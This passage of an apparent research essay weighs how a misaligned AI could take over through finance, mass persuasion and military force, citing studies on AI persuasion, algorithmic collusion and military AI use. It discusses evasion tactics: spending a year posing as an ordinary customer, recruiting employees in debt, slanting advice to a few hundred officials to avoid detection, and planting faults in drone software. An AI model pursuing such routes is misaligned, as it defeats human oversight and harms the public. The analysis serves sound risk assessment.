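The program's order was about 4% of a normal day's volume in those futures. With daily volatility of 2%, the square-root rule predicts a fall of about 0.4%, less than a tenth of the actual fall. The rule works while other traders are willing to buy. Once their trading programs stop buying, a fairly small sale can do enormous damage. Crashing a market therefore costs much less than buying it, but this crash gave the seller no power over anyone.

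Nearly five years later, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to this manipulation, though people still dispute how much his orders mattered. The delay suggests that a careful manipulator could go unnoticed for much longer than a fast takeover would take.

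Trading systems can also distort prices without anyone telling them to. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on trading, describes simulations in which AI speculators learned to hold back from acting on what they knew. This raised their shared profits, though they had no agreement and exchanged no messages. Some held back because they had learned that a competitor would punish them for trading aggressively. Others did so because they shared the same learning flaws. Researchers call this second effect "artificial stupidity", and it persists even in efficient markets.

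Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested how quickly pricing algorithms can learn to collude by simulating two firms whose algorithms saw only market prices and their own profits. The algorithms could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, they had also learned punishments that made it unprofitable for either firm to undercut the other for a single round. 50,000 rounds would take 137 years if firms changed prices once a day, but five weeks if they changed them once a minute.

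These markets are simple simulations, and the algorithms earned higher profits without gaining control of anything. The finding matters more for detection, because trading systems that coordinate through prices alone would leave no messages like the ones the agents in the Hugging Face attack left for each other, which helped investigators reconstruct it.

Even a huge fall in share prices needn't spread to other markets. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November 2026, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had made the swings worse by cutting their borrowing, but that the effect on other markets was limited.

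### Circuit breakers, identity checks and settlement

Circuit breakers are rules that stop trading when prices move too far. After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges introduced short pauses for individual shares, and they now stop the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. A pause interrupts the kind of automatic selling seen in that crash, where falling prices triggered more sales. An AI that traded without moving prices that far would not trigger a pause.

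Banks and brokers also have to check who owns an account. An AI can't legally own one, so it needs a willing person, a front company or a stolen identity. Identity checks sometimes fail. North Korea has placed its own IT workers inside cryptocurrency companies, according to NDTV Profit. In the US, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's shares has to disclose it within five business days, and large acquisitions usually have to wait 30 days for a competition review. Lawfully buying a large company would therefore take too long for the shortest scenarios.

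Trades in US shares settle, or become final, one business day after they are made, which leaves some time to notice a fraud and block the proceeds. Cryptocurrency transfers settle in minutes, and usually nobody can reverse them, although the issuers of some tokens can freeze those tokens.

All these safeguards delay an attacker by hours, days or weeks, so they work best against a plan that depends on speed. They offer less protection against an AI that has spent a year opening accounts and behaving like an ordinary customer.

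Regulators began to worry about AI agents specifically during 2026. In *Agents of change* (2026), a June speech, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden argued that central banks must adapt quickly. She said that expecting a human to approve every action was "unlikely to be realistic", as Euronext reports. The Bank was considering kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if AI went wrong, and whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions in an emergency.

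In October the Financial Stability Board, which sets international standards, told firms to decide in advance when an AI agent must ask a human for approval. It also dropped an earlier suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Jonathan Hall, a departing member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, was less worried, arguing that firms have always delegated work to agents whose aims differ from their own. He thinks the answer is good governance rather than new regulation, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

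### Firms that already depend on AI

People who take fast takeover seriously can accept that most of these obstacles are real. In Morgan S's account, money is only an intermediate step, and the AI's likely final move is to release an engineered disease. The AI may not need to buy companies if, as Christiano imagines, they have already put it in charge of their work.

A survey of British finance, published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026, found that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% (about two firms) had agents with broad autonomy. A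 global survey in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* found that about 21% of financial firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage.

On these figures, AI in late 2026 could not take over British finance simply by disobeying. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* similarly concluded that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow rapidly. In November the committee still saw only limited use of agents in the most important functions. It also warned that many agents reacting to the same information could move deposits and investments too fast for banks and regulators to respond, even if each agent worked as intended. The Bank is studying this with the Bank for International Settlements in Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers into simulated markets.

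The survey's figures on suppliers are less reassuring. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material. For such systems, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts. A supplier's AI could do damage without broad autonomy. For example, a fraud detector could let certain payments through, or a coding assistant could leave a backdoor in a bank's software. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that shared technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

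Such dependence would make finance easier to disrupt than to control. Governments can freeze accounts, cancel trades and close markets, and they have done so at great cost. In 2015 Greece shut its banks for three weeks and limited withdrawals from cash machines to €60 a day. An AI embedded in the payment system might still deter a government from acting by making it impossible to reopen the banks without its help. Breeden's idea of having one bank take over another's basic functions would reduce that threat, unless both banks bought their AI from the same supplier.

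## Media and mass persuasion

Officials can close a market or freeze an account, so an AI has a reason to influence what they believe and what the public will let them do. "Persuasion", the usual term for this in takeover stories, covers at least four activities, and an AI could be excellent at one and poor at the others.

Persuading one person in conversation might mean getting an engineer to approve a software update. Shifting public opinion means changing enough people's views to alter an election or a policy. Manipulating key officials means getting a few people with authority to make a particular decision. Controlling what people see means running, or secretly altering, the news sites, social media feeds and AI assistants people use to follow events. Whoever controls a feed can influence its readers without arguing with them, for instance by hiding a warning.

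Tegmark's Omegas need to shift public opinion, which they do through news channels they control. In *AI 2027* and Clymer's story, the AI needs to influence only officials, whom it advises or feeds false intelligence. Bostrom's AI has to manipulate the people guarding it, and Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable has to recruit some helpers. Gwern's Clippy never wins the public over, because it only has to keep people confused for a few days. The fastest stories therefore depend least on mass persuasion, the kind of persuasion researchers have studied most.

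### How well AI persuades in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, in which 19 language models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that was trying to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the AI's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. Those who talked to GPT-4o still showed 36–42% of the original effect a month later.

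The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers estimated that an AI combining all the best choices would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed. Nearly 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

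*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled persuaders. The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The team also recruited professional canvassers and ran a tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public.

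| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost. The AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can deliver. Participants were bad at judging that information, and were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

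In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the team recontacted the participants, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the first.

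The results are good evidence that AI can beat skilled people in a short written argument. They are weaker evidence about the persuasion a takeover would need, since the participants had volunteered to talk to a stranger for money and had little to lose by changing their minds. A change of opinion also doesn't reliably lead to action. An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that AI could get people to sign petitions and donate, but that its effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated.

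Chatbots have persuaded voters in experiments held around real elections. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested short chatbot conversations before votes in the United States, Canada and Poland. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that chatbots in this study and the 2025 British work often moved opposition voters by 10 points or more.

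### Outside the laboratory

Political campaigns now use chatbots on people who never signed up for an experiment. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group backing the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about one in a hundred, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The candidate won easily, but nobody knows whether the chatbot changed any votes because the group didn't compare these voters with similar voters who weren't texted.

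Vector Political, which sells such chatbots and has an incentive to make them sound popular, reported a similar response rate. It told Javaid (2026), for *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, again about one per hundred texts.

Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot that informs voters rather than trying to persuade them. They gave some California voters a chatbot that answered questions about the November 2024 referendums, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions but had no clear effect on how they voted or whether they said they had voted. Getting information through an AI doesn't by itself seem to move voters in any particular direction.

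The best field evidence on controlling what people see comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users in 2023 to a feed ordered by X's algorithm or a chronological one. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the study included 4,965 active users, and the effects persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. Users had started following conservative activists and kept following them.

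A social media feed can reach people without their agreeing to a conversation, so it is a more practical tool than a chatbot for influencing a whole country. But the change on X was a few points over seven weeks, with no detectable change in which party people identified with. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found little or no political effect from switching off their algorithms.

### From a measured effect to a whole population

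To get from an experiment to a country, multiply three numbers:

shift in the population = share reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage

Suppose an AI has a month to influence a country with 50 million voters. It can text 80% of them, and 1% of those reply, as in Wisconsin. If the conversation wins over an extra 5% of those who reply, the AI gains 20,000 supporters, or 0.04% of voters.

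The AI would do much better by taking over assistants people already use. Surveys find that 10–15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. The table uses 12%. It also includes a more extreme case, in which half of all voters discuss the issue with an assistant the AI controls.

| Route | Voters who have the conversation | Gain with a 5-point effect | Gain with a 13-point effect |
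|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 0.8% | 0.04% of voters | 0.1% |
| Assistants people already ask about elections | 12% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Assistants that half of all voters use | 50% | 2.5% | 6.5% |

The calculation assumes that ordinary people respond as much as paid volunteers, that each has one conversation, and that a five-point rise in average agreement produces five new supporters per hundred people. It also assumes that the AI controls every assistant in its row and that nobody campaigns against it. Most of these assumptions favor the AI, but the calculation also assumes that people who change their minds don't influence their friends, which does not. If about a third of the effect lasts beyond a month, even the 6.5% falls to roughly 2%.

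A gain of 0.6% could decide a close election, but a takeover lasting weeks may not coincide with one. Even if it did, a new American president takes office about eleven weeks after the vote. The plan in Tegmark's story works because the Omegas have years to carry it out.

Getting enough people to talk to a chatbot is a bigger obstacle to mass persuasion than money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. Using chatbots to win over 5% of the 50 million voters would therefore cost $120–185 million, a small part of the roughly $3.3 billion that thieves kept after the Binance theft of October 2026. But the same study concludes that chatbots probably aren't a substantial threat to democracies yet, because it is hard to reach enough people with them.

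Ben Tappin, who co-led the 2025 British experiments, makes this argument more generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best message is rarely even tens of times as persuasive as an average one. An AI that wanted to influence a country would therefore gain more by controlling a popular channel than by improving its arguments.

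### Swarms and trusted assistants

An AI could reach more people by joining conversations they are already having. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha, Bostrom and others, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI agents that pose as people on social media. The agents keep the same identities for months and remember what they have said. They pursue a shared goal but vary their tone and wording, so software that looks for accounts posting the same thing may miss them.

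A swarm of this kind could map who talks to whom, join the communities most likely to be receptive and run huge numbers of small tests to see which messages work. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, so thousands of agents could make a fringe view look like common sense without having to win arguments. They could also harass a journalist or an official until they withdrew from public life, or fill the web with false stories that later AI models would learn from.

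Exposing the swarm might even help it, because people who know that many of the accounts they see are fake may stop believing real ones, including those of people trying to warn them. In a takeover, a few days of this confusion could matter more than a lasting change of opinion.

Schroeder and colleagues say these harms could happen under certain conditions, but they have no measurement of a swarm changing a country's politics. The incidents of summer 2026 showed that large numbers of agents can coordinate, but those agents mostly wrote to each other. An agent in AISI's tests used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who was not persuaded.

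Trusted assistants may be a larger opportunity. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that whoever supplies the models can decide which positions they argue for. A misaligned AI running inside a popular assistant would already have an audience that had chosen to talk to it.

But steering all those people in one direction would be hard to hide. Journalists and researchers can put the same question to several assistants and compare the answers, and companies keep records of what their models write. An AI would be less likely to be caught if it gave slanted advice to a few hundred important users and behaved normally with everyone else.

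### Limited attention and competing messages

Sceptics say that fears about AI propaganda focus too much on how it is produced. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that distributing disinformation has always been harder than producing it, and that AI hasn't changed this. Personalisation never added more than a point in the 2025 experiments, which weakens the common reply that AI can write a different message for every reader.

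People also receive far more political messages than they want. Americans received an estimated 15 billion political texts in 2022, about 50 for every phone in the country, according to Washingtonian's *Why are annoying political texts out of control* (2024). An AI's messages would compete with the rest, many of which will soon come from AI too, whereas participants in the experiments heard from one persuader with nobody arguing back.

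Past campaigns give little reason to expect large effects. Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that relying on human staff made the operation expensive and slow, and that AI would remove both problems. That may be true, but cheaper posts wouldn't have helped much if the other 99% of users weren't paying attention.

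Nyhan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026). They expect most people to keep seeing little political news and think lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. They worry more that governments that control AI development could build their preferred version of events into the models. An AI that controlled its successors' training could presumably do the same, though over years.

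Warnings can also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested brief warnings in two experiments with about 3,200 Americans in total and found that they cut the AI's persuasive effect by about 46%. In other research, labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive, so the wording of a warning probably matters.

The sceptics are convincing about elections and lasting public opinion. Their evidence applies less to a crisis, when people pay close attention, have little reliable information and must decide quickly, and it barely applies to an AI that needs to influence only a few people.

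### Reaching a few people with access

An AI can sometimes skip persuasion by impersonating someone the target already obeys. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, voters received calls from an AI imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote. US regulators then made AI-generated voice calls illegal, Wisconsin Public Radio reports. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

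Impersonation works only until somebody checks. A minister can call back on a known number, and important orders usually require more than a phone call. Impersonation is therefore most useful for causing delay or prompting a single irreversible act, such as a payment.

An AI that wants a real accomplice can choose whom to approach. Suppose 300 employees could each give it the access it needs, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing. If it asked all of them, the chance that at least one would agree is about 95%. But if one in ten of those who refused reported the approach, the AI could expect about 30 reports. If it asked people one at a time and the first report ended the attempt, its chance of success would fall to about 9%.

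Finding the right person and avoiding suspicion matter much more here than average persuasiveness. An AI can improve its odds by learning who is in debt, angry with the company or already sympathetic to AI. The company can lower those odds by making it easy to report suspicions and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions.

A trusted adviser, such as Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, is in an even better position to persuade. An official who has received good advice for a year has sensible reasons to follow the next recommendation, and may lack the time or knowledge to check it. The adviser needs no unusual power of persuasion, but it needs months of good service, so this approach belongs to the covert phase. Persuading commanders to stand down in the open phase would be harder, because they would know that something was wrong.

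### Superpersuasion

Some writers go further and suppose that a sufficiently advanced AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything. This hypothesis, usually called superpersuasion, is much stronger than the claim that AI persuades better than people do. Sam Altman predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He now seems to have been right about persuasion in short written conversations about policy. But a system that moves people by 13 points when a champion debater moves them by eight may still be unable to persuade a loyal guard to open a door.

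Existing experiments give some reasons to doubt that superpersuasion is possible. Elite debaters, despite their practice and preparation, moved people only 3.6 points further than random members of the public did, which suggests that skill has limited returns in a short conversation. Greater scale doesn't obviously lead to superpersuasion either. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues measured a gain of 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, going from 13 points to 50 would take more than twenty further tenfold increases. Better training could raise persuasiveness faster, but Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of communication in which people's psychology sets a hard limit.

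But averages can hide large individual changes. A 13-point shift could mean that everybody moved a little or that about one person in eight completely reversed their opinion. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Some may only have moved from mildly against to mildly in favour, but the figure shows that many people's views on ordinary policy questions can change.

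The experiments also can't show what an AI might achieve with months of conversation and detailed knowledge of its target. Fraudsters and cult leaders have persuaded people to give up their savings or their families. They usually select vulnerable people and isolate them from friends who would object, so their success is evidence that some people can be talked into terrible decisions, but not that almost anyone can.

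Yudkowsky tried to test a version of this idea, beginning in 2002. He played an AI locked in a box and talked by text with a volunteer, who played a guard who had promised to keep it there. He reported persuading the guard to let him out in three of five games. The players kept the conversations secret, and the guards knew that no real AI would escape, so the games show little more than that some confident people gave in.

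A better test would give participants a strong reason to refuse. Researchers could, for instance, give each person £500 and a password, let them keep the money only if they kept the password secret, and have an AI try to extract the password over several weeks. If successive models succeeded with 4%, 5% and 6% of people, superpersuasion would look unlikely any time soon. A jump from 5% to 60% would be alarming, particularly if the rate stayed high when participants had been warned and could consult a friend or another AI. Researchers should also test repeated conversations separately, because nobody yet knows whether their effects add up or people stop listening.

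## Militaries and physical force

An AI that can't persuade people might still compel them, so most takeover stories eventually give it some hard power. Steckler is sceptical that an AI could get this by taking over existing weapons, building new ones, or getting soldiers not to fight. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

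How much force an AI needs depends on what people could still do to it. The US has more than 2 million troops, spread over bases in about 80 countries and territories. If an AI neutralised 99% of them, more than 20,000 would remain, and a few hundred people with explosives could wreck a data centre if they knew which one to attack. An AI would therefore have to stop nearly everyone, hide its computers, or make people afraid to destroy them.

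### Advice and control

In 2026 armed forces used AI mainly for advice. An AI that recommends targets influences one decision at a time, and an officer can refuse each recommendation, but an AI that controls an aircraft can act without anyone's agreement.

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. They used AI to summarise intelligence, help rank targets and build strike packages (plans that match aircraft and weapons to targets), according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The best-known system, Palantir's Maven, recognises objects in images and has recently added general models such as Claude. Image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000, according to one official cited in Steckler's *Confronting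 the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank.

But 13,000 strikes in 38 days is only about 340 a day, a fifteenth of the 5,000 a day that the Maven programme also claims in War on the Rocks. The military presumably ran short of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting long before it ran short of suggested targets, and the same shortages would have limited even a perfect planner.

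However, at 5,000 targets a day, or one every 17 seconds, it becomes hard to tell advice from control. If 50 people shared the checking around the clock, each would have about 14 minutes per target. With five people, each would have less than a minute and a half. A person would still approve every strike, but the software would in effect have chosen most of them.

On 28 February a missile strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156 to more than 175, and many of the dead were children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its systems didn't share information. Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column, cites a Bloomberg report that over-reliance on the AI system Maven was a major factor, along with outdated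 intelligence. Planners were rushing to identify about 1,000 targets in the war's early hours. A misaligned AI could exploit the same haste by leaving out a note like the analyst's, though neither account describes a misaligned AI.

Bad advice from a chatbot also nearly caused a clash with China that spring. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, which it wrongly identified as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely and found the mistake. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays this account from CNN, whose sources were anonymous. One of them said the report "almost started a war".

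*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argues that the technology industry is so focused on imaginary rogue machines that it overlooks dangers like this one, which arose under direct human supervision. Biddle is right that the incident didn't require an AI with goals of its own. It also makes one part of the takeover stories more believable, because the AIs in *AI 2027* and Clymer's story use false intelligence to push countries towards war. An AI that deliberately fabricated intelligence could choose a claim that is harder to check than one about a ship's cargo.

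Software of this kind is spreading quickly. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the Pentagon's internal AI platform went from launch order to first release in 54 days. In about six months it gained 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defence workforce, who built 100,000 custom agents. These figures measure use of the platform rather than how much the military depends on it, and many of the agents may do little more than fill in forms.

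A dispute with Anthropic better shows how hard it can be to stop using a system. The company refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned it, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that President Trump launched a major air attack on Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools within hours of announcing that the government would stop using them. The military has since signed up several other suppliers, which should make it easier to drop any one supplier.

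Drones in use today are far less autonomous than the phrase "AI-powered" suggests. Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, and Steckler found that each still needs at least one human pilot. The onboard AI usually helps with navigation or with the last stretch of the flight, where it can keep the drone on course to a target the pilot has already selected if jamming cuts the radio link. AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from about 10–20% to 70–80%, and a guidance module can cost as little as $300. But Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people fly better than the available software.

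### Taking over existing weapons

An AI could win with existing weapons only if three conditions held. Armed forces would have to own many machines that can move and fire without a crew. The AI would need a way to command those machines, through a network, a software update or the company that makes them. And the forces that still had human crews would have to be too weak to win.

Cotra, in *Could a company overpower nations*, explains why governments might make their own militaries dependent on AI. Police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, and a country will similarly need AI to protect itself from other people's AI. Eventually, she argues, every military would depend wholly on AI for defence against everyone else's AI-run forces. Developers would probably have trained these systems in similar ways, so the American and Chinese ones might both be misaligned. They could then cooperate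 against both governments even if they had different goals.

In Cotra's argument, each government could see the danger and still judge that falling behind was worse. Steckler cites Khursheed's *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, as a summary of stories like this. In the most common version, the AI turns drones and other systems against the military that built them.

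Civilian robots could add to the danger. RAND, an American research institute, warns that if robots with good mobility, skilful hands and powerful onboard computers become common, a single software update might put millions of them under a hostile AI's control. It still expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks existing safety practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly.

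Steckler's main objection is that armed forces don't own such weapons and won't for a long time. The US military has thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and tens of thousands of tactical vehicles. This equipment is generally guarded, crewed by people and not connected to the internet, so an AI couldn't take a tank by hacking it. Even the drones need people to switch them on or launch them from a catapult.

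Replacing all this would be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles made them obsolete. The Army spent twelve years replacing a fitness test. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but by its August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were a $100,000 model that had struggled in Ukraine.

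Steckler's Carnegie study identifies eight kinds of barrier to military adoption of AI, including technical limits, military culture, bureaucracy and a shortage of factories. Small drones can't carry the computers and batteries that the best models need, and the top object-recognition models that fit on them perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Soldiers can also ignore equipment they don't trust. Some Army units that were told to use the Shadow drone alongside their helicopters left it at home when they deployed. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI-based update because he wasn't sure about using the system in combat.

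The study and the sceptical essay have the same author, so they count as one opinion, but others broadly agree with it. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, also blames American institutions rather than technology for the slow adoption of military AI. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at CNAS, told Rodriguez in October 2025 that competition could eventually push humans out of battlefield decisions, because war would become too fast for them. He expects this to take decades.

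Steckler's own evidence also shows that some barriers can fall quickly. Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and now it can take as little as two weeks. He concludes that a total war with a country like China would reduce most of the barriers, though building factories and training an army to use new machines would still take time. That would give an AI another reason to stoke fear between the great powers, because a frightened government might remove in a year the obstacles that had protected it for decades.

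Poor battlefield connections could both hinder and help an AI trying to take control of weapons. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will take place where connections are poor or absent. Such conditions make it hard for an AI in a data centre to control weapons at the front. Pilots in Ukraine also control some drones through fibre-optic cables that an AI on the internet couldn't reach. But poor connections are also the main military reason for building autonomous drones. An AI that had helped write their software could have planted a fault months before a takeover, and their owners might then be unable to call them back.

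An AI that could make weapons useless might not need to control them. Foreign Policy predicts that armed forces will adopt AI agents over the next few years for work that includes logistics, maintenance and offensive cyber operations. Steckler's helicopters may be safe from hackers, but they burn several hundred litres of fuel an hour and can't fly for long without spare parts. If a misaligned AI decided which parts go where, it could ground much of an air force by sending the wrong ones.

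This would work more slowly than switching the helicopters off. Bases keep reserves of fuel, and soldiers can go back to telephones and paper lists if they still know how. Data centres often hold only a day or two of fuel for their generators, so an AI that shut down the power grid would run short of power before many of the bases did.

The two sides are mostly describing different years. Steckler makes a much stronger case about the armed forces of late 2026, which an AI could not seize in weeks by hacking. Cotra is writing about what those forces may become, and slow adoption only delays that outcome.

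### Building new weapons

An AI that builds its own weapons doesn't have to wait for armies to change, but it needs factories, materials and time. It also has to keep people from noticing, or keep them from stopping it if they notice. Steckler mentions that the AI could build autonomous factories, take over automated ones or persuade people to do the manufacturing.

Suppose an AI uses 10,000 robots to build more robots until it has 2.5 million, somewhat more than the number of people in the US armed forces. That takes eight doublings, since 10,000 × 2⁸ is 2.56 million. The last doubling is the hardest, because it produces half of all the robots.

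| Doubling time | Time for eight doublings | Robots built per week in the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8 weeks | 1.28 million |
| 1 month | 8 months | about 300,000 |
| 6 months | 4 years | about 49,000 |
| 1 year | 8 years | about 25,000 |

The starting number is realistic. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, though none could build a copy of itself. The later numbers are very large by today's standards. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024. That is roughly 10,000 a week, and most are arms bolted to a factory floor. Even the slowest row of the table ends with more than twice that output.

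In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how quickly AI could expand physical production. In their account, AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories that need no human labour could then double about once a year with present physical technology, and speed up from there. Davidson and Hadshar estimate doubling times of days or weeks only for the last stage, which relies on tiny self-replicating machines. Building a robot army in eight weeks would therefore require that last-stage technology from the start.

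Making enough precise motors, gears and batteries, and the machines that produce them, would be harder than getting the raw materials. If each robot weighed 60 kilograms, the 1.28 million built in the final week would weigh about 77,000 tonnes, roughly 3% of the weight of the cars the world makes in a week.

An AI could save time by converting existing factories. In *AI 2027*, production reaches a million robots a month partly this way. At that rate, 2.5 million robots would take about eleven weeks once the factories were ready. Getting factories ready has taken much longer in the past. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and reached one bomber an hour in 1944. American output of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, or four doublings in four years, with a government that wanted them urgently and a population willing to help. Better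 planning could beat that, perhaps by a lot, but doubling output every week would require growth about fifty times as fast.

Small drones are a more promising weapon than humanoid robots for an AI trying to take over quickly. Ukraine already makes hundreds of thousands of them a month with human workers and existing technology. At 300,000 a month, making 2.5 million would take a little over eight months. But armies use up drones like ammunition, and at Ukraine's rate of 9,000 a day, 2.5 million would last about nine months. The drones would also need pilots, unless much better software could run on a cheap drone.

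The supply of parts is concentrated. Chinese drones make up over 80% of the world market, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the US is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American weapons can't use Chinese components. An AI wouldn't have to follow that rule, but it would be ordering millions of motors and batteries from a few suppliers in a country whose government watches its exports closely.

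Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with exclusive access to a vast workforce of superintelligent AIs could quickly develop weapons that threaten the US military. She is discussing what the company's leaders might do, but a misaligned AI in control of the company would have the same workforce. Her argument depends on a fast takeoff, because if several companies had similar systems, governments could buy an equally good defence.

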